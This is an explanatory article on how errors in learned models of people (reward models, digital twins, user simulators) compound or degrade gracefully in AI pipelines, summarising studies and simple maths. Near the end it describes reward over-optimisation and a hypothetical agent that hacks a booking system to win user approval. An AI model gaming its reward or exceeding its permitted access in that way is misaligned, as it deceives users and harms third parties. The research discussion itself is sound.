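# Graceful degradation and error compounding in pipelines of learned models of human behaviour

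## Systems that act on predictions of people

Many AI systems decide what to do by predicting something about a person. A driverless car sets its speed after estimating whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb. Developers train a chatbot to give answers that a second model predicts people will like. Both rely on a learned human model, which is trained on data about people to predict their actions, preferences or approval.

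Systems that act on predictions of people differ greatly in how they perform when those predictions are wrong. In graceful degradation, a small loss of model accuracy makes the system only slightly worse. In error compounding, small mistakes accumulate over time or as one model feeds another, so the total error grows faster than the error of any single prediction.

### Actions, preferences and approval

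An action is the easiest of these to check, because the person soon does it or doesn't, but choosing what to predict still takes some care. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) distinguishes a pedestrian's intention to cross from a forecast that the pedestrian will be on the road. Someone may have decided to cross and still be waiting for a gap in traffic. Researchers can check the forecast against video footage, but they depend on human annotators' judgements for the intention.

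A preference is harder to get at, since all that anyone can collect is choices. An annotator reads two answers from a chatbot and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots on such choices, developers first fit a reward model to them. They often take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and add a part that produces a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. That number is the reward. The usual assumption linking it to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

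1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. A lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of comparisons, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding ten points to every reward would leave all the predicted choices as they were, so a reward model can rank two bad answers without giving any sign that both are bad.

Approval is a person's judgment of a particular act by the system, and it can differ from preference in ordinary cases. In the user study in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day. The study distinguished whether a task required an action from whether the participant wanted the assistant to take it automatically, ask first or never take it. A request for a ride to the airport requires booking one, for example,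 but the user may still want the assistant to ask before it books. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, similarly recommends that a permission system treat the limits on an agent separately from the content of the user's request. An approval-directed agent relies much more heavily on approval, taking whichever action it predicts its overseer would rate highest.

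Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, built a model that predicts one narrow kind of approval, consent to share personal data with the tools that an AI agent calls. They gave 205 people invented scenarios and recorded which data each would share. The model predicted held-out answers with 85.1% accuracy. Participants allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test data, so a program that always answered "allow" would have been right 69% of the time, but it would have shared all the data that people wanted to withhold. The data contained only "always share" and "never share" answers, so the result provides little evidence about requests on which people have no standing view.

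### Pipelines and stages

A pipeline is a system in which each model's output is the next model's input. A stage is one model together with its input and output. In RLHF, for example, a reward model learns from people's choices, and the chatbot then trains against the reward model, which stands in for the people.

The consent predictor also has two stages. The first uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping recommendations, to guess a user's decision from those of similar users. It passes its most reliable guesses as lines of text to a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which also reads the user's own earlier decisions and gives the final answer. Wu and colleagues passed on guesses for only about 35% of requests because passing on all of them made the final answers worse. The combination scored 85.1%, slightly better than the language model alone (84.4%) or the filtering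 alone (83.3%). But when the first stage passed on a wrong recommendation, the language model tended to follow it, even though its input also included the user's own decisions.

### Ways of being wrong

An accuracy figure applies only to the kind of case it was measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in. A pedestrian model trained in one city may do badly in another where people cross the street differently. In RLHF, training itself can cause the shift, because it pushes the chatbot towards high-reward answers that may be unlike any the annotators compared. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier studies of reward models that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not necessarily lead to robust behaviour later.

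More data from the new situation often helps with distribution shift, but it may not help a misspecified model, one whose assumptions rule out how people really behave. A clear example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her the whole time but never correctly predicted her path. There was no crosswalk there, and Fortune (2019) quoted the agency's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Perception was also part of the failure, as the changing labels show, but a system that doesn't account for people crossing outside crosswalks will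 mispredict their paths even when it detects them clearly.

Reward models rest on a similar but less obvious assumption. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out that they use a single reward to explain everyone's choices, although people differ. Suppose six in ten annotators prefer short answers and four prefer long ones. A single reward that ranks short answers higher is wrong about the same four people every time, and collecting more comparisons will not correct the error.

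These four people also show why it helps to separate random from systematic error. Random errors tend to cancel over many predictions, while systematic errors add up because they lean the same way each time. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines this for systems that infer a person's goals from their behaviour. Such systems usually assume "noisy rationality", meaning that people mostly take the better action and occasionally slip. But people are also short-sighted, or mistaken about how a device works. Someone who doesn't understand the controls of a robotic arm will keep moving it the wrong way, and the robot may infer that this is where they want it to go.

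Average error can also hide large differences between people. In the consent study, the model's accuracy averaged 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of users and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. For one person it was 49.0%, about the same as a coin toss. This user shared data freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but tended to refuse for finance, shopping and social ones. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model applied patterns from one group of tasks to the other. Worst-case error is the error on the least favourable person or situation, and a system can be useless or dangerous in that case even when its average error is low.

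A model can limit this damage if its confidence is low where its predictions are likely to be wrong. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its predictions that prove right, so about ninety of a hundred predictions made with 90% confidence should be correct. When the two-stage consent predictor reported a confidence of at least 0.91, it was right 94.4% of the time, which is roughly what calibration would require in that range. But only 25.9% of requests reached that level, and the user would have had to decide the rest.

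### Graceful degradation

The term "graceful degradation" comes from the engineering of reliable computers, where it was in use by the 1970s. *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems* (Borgerson and Freitas, 1975) models how such systems crash. Graceful degradation is easily confused with fault tolerance. A fault-tolerant system keeps working properly when a component fails, whereas a gracefully degrading one keeps working acceptably, perhaps at a reduced level, and gets worse in a controlled way as the faults become more severe. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) makes a similar distinction for neural networks. Fault tolerance also rests on assumptions, typically a limit on how many parts fail at once. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) recommend graceful degradation as a complement for when those assumptions are false.

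Graceful degradation requires someone to decide what behaviour is acceptable when full performance isn't possible. Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, proposed writing a family of specifications for a program, with stricter ones for when more constraints hold and looser ones for when fewer do, so that the program still has a standard to meet when some constraints fail.

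*Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) analyses a lift control system in which the drive controller stops at every floor by default. A separate dispatcher sends the controller a list of floors where passengers are waiting, which it can use to skip the others. If the dispatcher fails, the ride is slow but everyone still arrives. If any one of certain other parts fails, such as the drive motor or the sensor that detects a closed door, the lift has no useful function.

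Shelton and Koopman propose a measure of graceful degradation. A system of n components has 2^n combinations of working and failed components. They count the combinations in which the system is still of some use, take the base-2 logarithm, and divide by n. The result is 0 for a brittle system, which works only when every component does, and close to 1 for a system that remains useful with almost any set of surviving components. A system with ten components and 32 useful combinations would score 0.5.

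Their model assumes that a failed component stops sending output, so the other components detect the failure at once. It explicitly excludes components that send well-formed but wrong information, which is how a learned model of human behaviour usually fails. A wrong prediction arrives on time and in the same format as a right one, so the next component can't detect the failure from a missing signal.

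*Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) applies the term to machine learning, concentrating on vision systems. The survey defines graceful degradation as optimising the drop in a model's performance as its inputs move further from its training data. Dymond's main concern is that models often make errors with high confidence, so the core requirement is that a model can detect when its predictions are uncertain. In "passive" approaches, the model then handles the uncertainty by itself. A disaster-response drone might flag its prediction as uncertain, or give a coarser answer, such as that an area is flooded, without naming the type of land under the water. In "active" approaches, the model takes in further information and updates, for instance by asking an operator to label the image.

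A stricter requirement can apply to a system that acts on a learned human model. Its performance must fall in proportion to the loss of prediction accuracy, and its worst outcome must stay bounded. Dymond's definition includes neither condition. Both concern the actions that follow from a prediction, and the bound is needed because a single action can do more harm than many correct ones make up for.

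As predictions become less accurate, the performance of a gracefully degrading system declines gradually to some tolerable floor, while that of a brittle system stays high and steady and then drops suddenly. The brittle system may well look better when predictions are accurate, so a test that only covers accurate predictions can favour the wrong design.

Hong and colleagues show that a small error in a model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the goals inferred from that behaviour. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, they can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose goals the system gets badly wrong. They also show that the error is bounded under an assumption about how smoothly behaviour depends on goals. Roughly, if raising the reward for something has made an action less attractive, raising it further must never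 make that action attractive again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the average error of the human model, where c is a constant that is larger when behaviour identifies the goals more precisely.

The bad case is contrived, as the paper acknowledges, and the paper's experiments with simulated and real human data support the optimistic reading. But the paper also gives a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails. In addition, the bound applies to error in the inferred reward, not to performance. Some environments amplify small errors in the reward into large differences in outcome, so performance is not guaranteed to degrade gradually even where the bound holds.

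### A scheduling assistant

A hypothetical assistant that arranges meetings combines the three kinds of prediction. Its user writes that she needs to go over the budget with a colleague this week. The first model infers what she wants, perhaps half an hour in the morning, before Thursday. The second predicts how the colleague will answer a proposal based on that inference. The third receives the proposal and the predicted answer, and predicts whether the user would approve of the assistant sending the invitation without asking her. If the third model predicts that she would, the assistant sends the invitation; otherwise, it asks her first.

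Each model is right 95% of the time when tested separately on correct inputs. This is optimistic compared with the consent study, where the predictor came near that figure only on the quarter of requests about which it was most confident. How often the whole chain goes wrong also depends on whether the three models tend to fail on the same cases.

Each of the three models still produces an output when it is wrong. If the first model predicts that the user wants a half-day meeting when they want half an hour, the second will still predict the colleague's answer to a half-day meeting, and may predict it correctly. The second stage then passes its own test even though the user never wanted that proposal.

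## How accurate learned models of people are

The consent predictor had only two answers to choose between. Many systems must predict something harder, such as a person's answer to a question they have never been asked, or their side of a whole conversation. Developers often use large language models for this. A digital twin is a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. A user simulator is a language model that plays a human user so that developers can train or test another system without recruiting people.

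Researchers have compared both with real people. Their headline results range from a correlation of about 0.2 to an error rate of 1.3%, in large part because they measured different things.

### Digital twins of 1,784 people

In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on real people and their digital twins. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026. The studies had 1,784 participants, according to Scimex's news release, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

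In an earlier project, the participants had spent about two and a half hours on average answering more than 500 questions covering demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and some classic psychology experiments. To make a twin, the researchers put one person's answers (about 128,000 characters) into the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They then gave each twin the same new surveys as its human counterpart and compared the two on 164 outcomes registered in advance, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

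Accuracy in this study is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the length of the scale. An accuracy of 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 7 therefore means that the twin is off by 1.5 points on average, not that 75% of its answers match the person's.

| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
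| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Personal data contributed little to the top accuracy figure. It added 0.014 to the accuracy of a model with no information about the person, and almost nothing to that of a model with only demographic facts. For comparison, when researchers asked people the same questions twice, their answers agreed at 0.817, though these questions were different from the ones used to test the models.

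The correlation says more about whether a twin resembles its particular person. Suppose people's answers to a question spread evenly along the scale. A program that always picks the midpoint will be off by a quarter of the scale on average, so its accuracy is 0.75, without any information about anyone. Peng and colleagues would score its correlation as zero, because they compute correlation across people: it is high only if the people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers. Squaring a correlation of 0.197 gives about 0.04, so the twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the variation between people on a typical outcome. The signal is real, since the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, but it is weak. (The model with no personal data scores above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied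 with the version.)

Correlation also has a limitation, because it can improve while individual predictions stay just as far off. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from the full data might answer 3 and 5. The second pair puts the two people in the right order, but each answer is still off by one point. Such twins could help a system that needs to know which of two customers is more likely to buy, but not one that needs to know whether a particular customer will buy.

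Some of the weakness lies in the personal data. The researchers also trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, on the same data plus real people's answers to the question it had to predict. Even with 650 such answers, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Hundreds of questions about someone's personality and past choices apparently contain only limited information about how they will answer a new one. The twins did fairly well by comparison, since without any real answers to the new question they matched the correlation of an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, though the accuracy of one trained on only about 75.

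Better language models have not closed the gap so far. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers. GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, with its temperature set to zero, gave the best overall results, raising the correlation to 0.232 and the accuracy to 0.752.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues trace the poor fit to five systematic differences between the twins and their humans.

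The twins' answers varied less from one another than the humans' did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was 0.252 of the scale away from its own person's answer but only 0.175 away from the answer the same model gave with no personal data. The data from two and a half hours of questions therefore did not move the model's answers far from its generic ones.

Where the personal data changed the answers, it moved them towards a stereotype. The fully informed twins were closer still, at 0.132, to twins built from demographics alone. Even with a woman's individual answers in its prompt, her twin tended to answer like an average woman of her age, education and politics, or like the model's representation of one.

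The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. This matters for the worst-case error, because a test on a mostly educated and moderate sample would overstate the twins' accuracy for other people.

The twins' opinions differed systematically from those of the people they simulated. The twins were more inclined to think that people are fair and can be trusted, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. They also found online ad targeting less intrusive. DAPLab, a Columbia research group that works on these twins, describes a "blue-shift" in which richer descriptions of a person can make the simulated opinions more progressive and less accurate. If so, adding personal data can sometimes increase a systematic error.

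The last distortion is that the twins were too rational and knew too much. They tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer, unlike the people they modelled. They also failed to reproduce the attraction and compromise effects, in which adding a third product to a choice shifts people's preference between the first two. In a newly designed experiment, the twins did not show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, but they showed it strongly in a classic experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training text included the classic experiment's published result.

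People could allow for these distortions if they could predict them. The researchers asked 68 respondents, mainly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments for humans and for twins. The average treatment effect on humans fell within the 95% confidence interval of the respondents' predictions in all five experiments, but the effect on twins fell outside the interval in three.

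### Simulated users against real ones

A user simulator has to hold a conversation, so it can differ from a person in more ways than a model that only answers survey questions. Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a retail or airline request, and an AI agent handles the request using a database and a company policy. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the right state and, for some tasks, whether the agent gave the customer the right information. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer with people.

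In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They defined a task's difficulty by how many times out of five a GPT-4o agent had succeeded at it with GPT-4o as the customer. They then recruited about 40 people in each of several groups in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and each person attempted four tasks with the same agent.

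The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American users and 50% of the time with simulated users. The 50% average arose because the tasks' success rates with simulated users were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The simulation was close to correct on average but much less accurate when the results were broken down by difficulty. Tasks that always failed with simulated users succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, and tasks that succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap across difficulty levels, which the study calls calibration error, was 15.1 percentage points.

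Some of the gap on the hardest tasks would probably have appeared even with a perfect simulator, since a task chosen because it failed five times in a row will sometimes succeed on the sixth. But chance in choosing the tasks can't easily explain why the gap depended on who the user was. The calibration error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was wider (33.4% against 52.1%), although the first figure comes from only 22 people. A developer who tested the agent only on simulated users would not have seen any of these gaps.

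An agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on 165 retail and airline tasks, using an agent based on GPT-5.2. It combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover the customer's behaviour (style, giving information, asking for clarification and reacting to errors), one covers how closely the agent's success rates with simulators match those with people, and one covers users' ratings of the agent afterwards. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

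Simulated customers were mostly easier to serve than people. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote short messages in 1.0% of turns, compared with 29.0% for people. Simulators often gave a full name, email address and order number at the start, where a person might just mention wanting to return something. They also tended to change approach quietly when a person would have complained. The agent did worse with four models fine-tuned for role play or user simulation than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

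The results on the separate measures are more mixed than the index suggests. GPT-4o scored 31.5 for communication style, while people scored 87.4. But its calibration error was 9.6 points, not much worse than the 8.1 points between one group of people and another. So a simulator can sound very unlike a customer and still give roughly the right success rates. Seshadri and colleagues found a larger error for GPT-4o. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhou and colleagues defined a task's difficulty by its average success across all the simulators, which reduces the effect of chance, though the agent and the tasks also differed.

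Telling the simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results so far. Seshadri and colleagues report that a prompt limiting politeness reduced the gap for some of the worst-fitted groups. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

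Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) had more success with detailed user profiles in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on a maths problem or a document. They used GPT-4o to extract a profile of the user from each conversation, with traits such as message length, how the user gave feedback and which concepts they understood. A simulator then used the profile in a new conversation with the same assistant, and a language model rated the result.

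Without profiles, the rank correlation between these ratings and the human ones was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. With the best kind of profile, it rose to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of using people. The profiles also cut the average tutoring message from 89.5 words to 23.5, compared with 15.5 for real users. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the rating model rather than the simulator, since the same model reached only 0.83 and 0.89 when it rated the real conversations.

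These are good results for comparing assistants, but the profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce. A developer could reuse the profiles to test a new assistant, as Dou and colleagues did for 18 assistants, but could not build a profile for a person whose conversation hasn't happened yet.

### Where the models do well

The most favourable figure comes from a much narrower task. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) contains 516 tasks in which an agent has to ask the user something before it can finish. The simulated user works from a short list of questions and answers. For example, if the agent asks which of two notes to attach to an email, the listed answer is the one about workout motivation. If the agent asks about something that isn't on the list, the simulated user deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself".

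Chen and colleagues read 312 of the replies and judged 4 wrong, an error rate of 1.3%. The choice of simulator also mattered less than in τ-bench, with the agent's success rate ranging from 39.2% to 44.5% across three OpenAI models. This is good evidence that a language model can pass on a known fact when asked for it. But no real users took part, and the researchers themselves judged whether a person with the same information would have replied similarly. Real users misread instructions and leave things out. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulators.

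The best-known positive result for digital twins comes from *Generative agent simulations of 1,000 people* (Park and colleagues, 2024). According to Peng and colleagues, Park's team built agents of over 1,000 individuals from interview transcripts, and the agents reached a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Relative accuracy is the agent's accuracy divided by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers. This adjustment is sound, since no model should have to predict a person's answers better than the person does. Interviews may also capture things that personality tests miss, though nobody seems to have compared the two on the same new questions.

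Centaur is a more general model, fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on choices that people made in psychology experiments. *Centaur* (2024), the preprint that introduced the model, reports a training set of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. It reports that Centaur also predicts behaviour accurately in experiments it was not trained on, including ones with a different cover story, structure or domain. The work appeared in *Nature* in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

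Centaur's critics mostly accept that it predicts well. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that it performs "remarkably well" on its developers' benchmark. The critics dispute the developers' suggestion that reproducing human behaviour is evidence of mechanisms similar to those of human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, and that it would fit almost any data with some statistical regularity, including patterns that no human would produce.

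If a model would have fitted impossible behaviour just as readily, its good fit gives little reason to trust it in situations unlike its training data. This can matter even for a system that needs only predictions, not a correct theory of the mind. Trust has to come from tests in those situations. In one such test, Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, and it did worse than GPT-4.1. They caution that the older Llama model underneath Centaur, or the way they formatted the questions, may have been responsible.

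### Why the results differ

The favourable and unfavourable results conflict less than they appear to. SimulatorArena's correlation of 0.77 is between averages for 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and problem difficulty, with about 17 conversations in each. Averaging within a group cancels most of the differences between individual users, which were large. When two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 85.3% of the time, and in 35.3% of cases only one of them reached the right answer.

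Group averages can also be hard to predict. The average answer of Peng and colleagues' digital twins was 0.352 standard deviations away from the human average, and the full personal data made it no more accurate than demographics did. A survey of digital twins has to get the average itself right, whereas SimulatorArena only has to rank assistants correctly, which a simulator could still do perfectly if it overrated every assistant by the same amount.

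Models also look more accurate on familiar questions. The General Social Survey has been public for decades, and a language model may have seen its results in training. The data that Peng and colleagues used to build their twins had earlier produced a relative accuracy of 88% on held-out questions from the original project, but many of the 19 later studies were new or unpublished. The default effect appeared in the famous experiment but not in the new one, which suggests how much difference familiarity can make.

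Dividing the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' twins by 0.817, the accuracy with which people matched their own answers, gives a relative accuracy of about 92%, higher than Park and colleagues' figure. But the same calculation gives 90% for the model with no personal data and 77% for random answers. A relative accuracy therefore means little without a generic model's score on the same questions. These percentages are only rough, because the 0.817 comes from other questions.

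Park and colleagues reported a higher correlation than Peng and colleagues did, but computed it across questions for each person. Almost everybody agrees more strongly with some survey statements than with others, so a twin can score well by giving typical answers, even if it gives the same answers for every person.

Even an agent's success rate depends on who judges it. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, human users judged the agent to have succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures. If agents succeed as often with a simulator as with people by the program's count, the simulator may still be a poor guide to whether people got what they wanted. A simulator can also behave quite unrealistically in a conversation that ends with the correct result.

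### Why more simulated people do not help

Across these studies, simulated people vary too little, cooperate too readily, reason too well and match some groups less accurately than others. Because these errors are systematic, averaging does not remove them.

Suppose that every simulated answer contains the same bias b, plus a random part with standard deviation s that differs from one simulated person to the next. The expected squared error of an average over n of them is

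b² + s²/n.

A larger n shrinks the second term but doesn't change the first. The typical errors below are in standard deviations and assume that b is 0.352, the average gap that Peng and colleagues measured, and that s is 1, the same spread as real people.

| Number asked | Error with real people | Error with digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
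| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins' average is about as good as the average of ten real people, no matter how many twins contribute to it.

The larger sample can do harm by making the wrong answer look precise. If the twins varied as much as people do, an ordinary margin of error for 1,000 of them would be about 0.06 standard deviations either way, and the actual error is nearly six times as large. The twins vary less than people, so the calculated margin would be even smaller.

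Using several different language models would remove the part of the error that differs between them, but much of the error seems to be shared. Zhou and colleagues found similar broad gaps in all 31 of their simulators, and most of the general-purpose ones made the agent appear to perform better than it did with people. Removing a shared bias requires some answers from real people to measure it against.

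The same problem arises when a system samples one simulated person many times. Suppose the scheduling assistant's second model simulates the colleague but is too agreeable, accepting a Thursday evening meeting in 60% of samples when the colleague would refuse. If the assistant uses the majority answer from a hundred independent samples, it will predict "yes" about 97% of the time.

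## How a wrong prediction becomes a wrong action

In the simplest case, one decision depends on one human model. The scheduling assistant predicts how much its user would value each possible meeting time and books the time with the highest prediction. An error matters only if it changes which time has the highest prediction. The user then loses the difference in true value between the best time and the one the assistant books.

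### When every prediction is close

Suppose that the predicted value of every action is within ε of its true value. Let A be the action that is really best, and B the action with the highest predicted value, which the system chooses. Then

true(B) ≥ predicted(B) − ε ≥ predicted(A) − ε ≥ true(A) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because B has the highest prediction. So choosing the action with the highest prediction loses at most 2ε, and the loss can come close to that. If ε is 1, the system might predict 9 for an action worth 10 and 9.1 for an action worth 8.1. It would then choose the second action and lose 1.9.

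This meets both conditions for graceful degradation. Halving the error halves the largest possible loss, and the loss stays bounded however many actions there are. If the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε, the errors don't change which action is chosen.

However, ε measures error in value, which can be large even when the error in predicting a person's behaviour is small. Suppose that slowing down has a loss of 1 for a driverless car and hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000. The human model gives a 0.05% chance that the pedestrian will step into the car's path, so keeping speed has an expected loss of 0.5, and the car keeps its speed. If the real chance is 2%, the expected loss is 20, so an error of less than two percentage points led to an action with 20 times the loss of slowing down.

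### When predictions are right only on average

Developers rarely know an upper limit on the error that holds for every action. They usually know only the average error, which gives much weaker protection.

Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 actions that are all worth exactly 0, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors nearly cancel when averaged over all the actions, but the system picks the action with the highest prediction, which is the one it overestimates most. On average, it predicts that this action is worth about 3.2. This effect is often called the optimiser's curse, and it slowly gets worse as the number of actions grows.

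| Actions to choose from | Predicted value of the chosen action | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0 |

In this example the system loses nothing by its choice, since every action is equally good. It would lose something if it also had a safe alternative, such as asking the user first, that was reliably worth 1. With 1,000 actions to consider, some action would almost always look better than that, so the system would almost never ask.

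Random error is less harmful when the actions differ in true value. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the chosen action has an average predicted value of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3, compared with 3.2 for the best action available. The system still does much better than it would by choosing at random, and it gains from considering more actions.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the system correctly predicts the values of 999 actions, all between 0 and 5, but predicts 10 for one worth −50. Its average error is only 0.06, yet it chooses the disastrous action every time. Choosing at random would select it once in a thousand tries.

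Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study a more general version of this problem. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed, misspecified objective leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. They argue that the results apply to any objective that today's industrial development pipelines produce. Whether they do depends on how well the conditions of the proof describe the environments where people use these systems, which is an empirical question.

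### Over-optimisation of reward models

Training a chatbot against a reward model is a search of this kind, over an enormous number of possible answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the best-known measurements, which come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). Gao's team used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained "proxy" reward models on its labels, optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

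The gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. The rise was roughly proportional to √K, where K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. One way of optimising is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a K of ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 when N is 1,000. Later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

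Gao's team didn't find a clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one, with an argument close to the example of 1,000 actions. They treat the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In their model, the data contain no information about an answer that appears in none of the comparisons, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. The most that a system can gain is then about what it would get by finding the best of those answers. If a share p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt, the gain is at most

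σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Optimisation raises this limit only until K reaches the logarithm of the effective amount of data. Further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors, though stopping earlier wastes some of the data.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy they found the value of N, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peak scores, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The returns to more data were therefore very small, because the 500-fold increase in comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

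The fit held up fairly well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. But the gold standard was always a model, so the experiment covers errors from too little data or noisy labels, not errors from people approving of the wrong thing.

*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives a hypothetical example. A user asks an AI agent to book a table at a full restaurant. The agent hacks the booking system and replaces someone else's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up, but would not have approved if they had known how the agent got it.

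Her talk also describes features that are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. If annotators like an occasional emoji, a reward model may learn that more emojis are better, because its training data included no answers with too many. A system trained to score well on that reward model then fills its answers with emojis. Dragan, who was then working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, argued that wrong goals had so far done little damage because systems couldn't yet pursue them very well in new situations.

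### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Some systems learn what people want from what they do, without asking for ratings. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. The system starts with a model of how people choose, given their preferences, and works backwards to the preferences that make the observed behaviour most likely. The usual model, noisy rationality, gives each action a probability proportional to

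e^(Q/β),

where Q is how good the action is for the person and β is how noisy their choices are. When there are only two actions and β is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

A wrong model of how people choose leads to wrong conclusions about what they want. Suppose someone would be 1 unit better off, in their own view, walking to the farther of two cafés, but they are short-sighted about the walk and go to the nearer one 90% of the time. Fitting a noisily rational model with β set to 1 gives the nearer café a value about 2.2 units higher for them, which is wrong in both size and direction.

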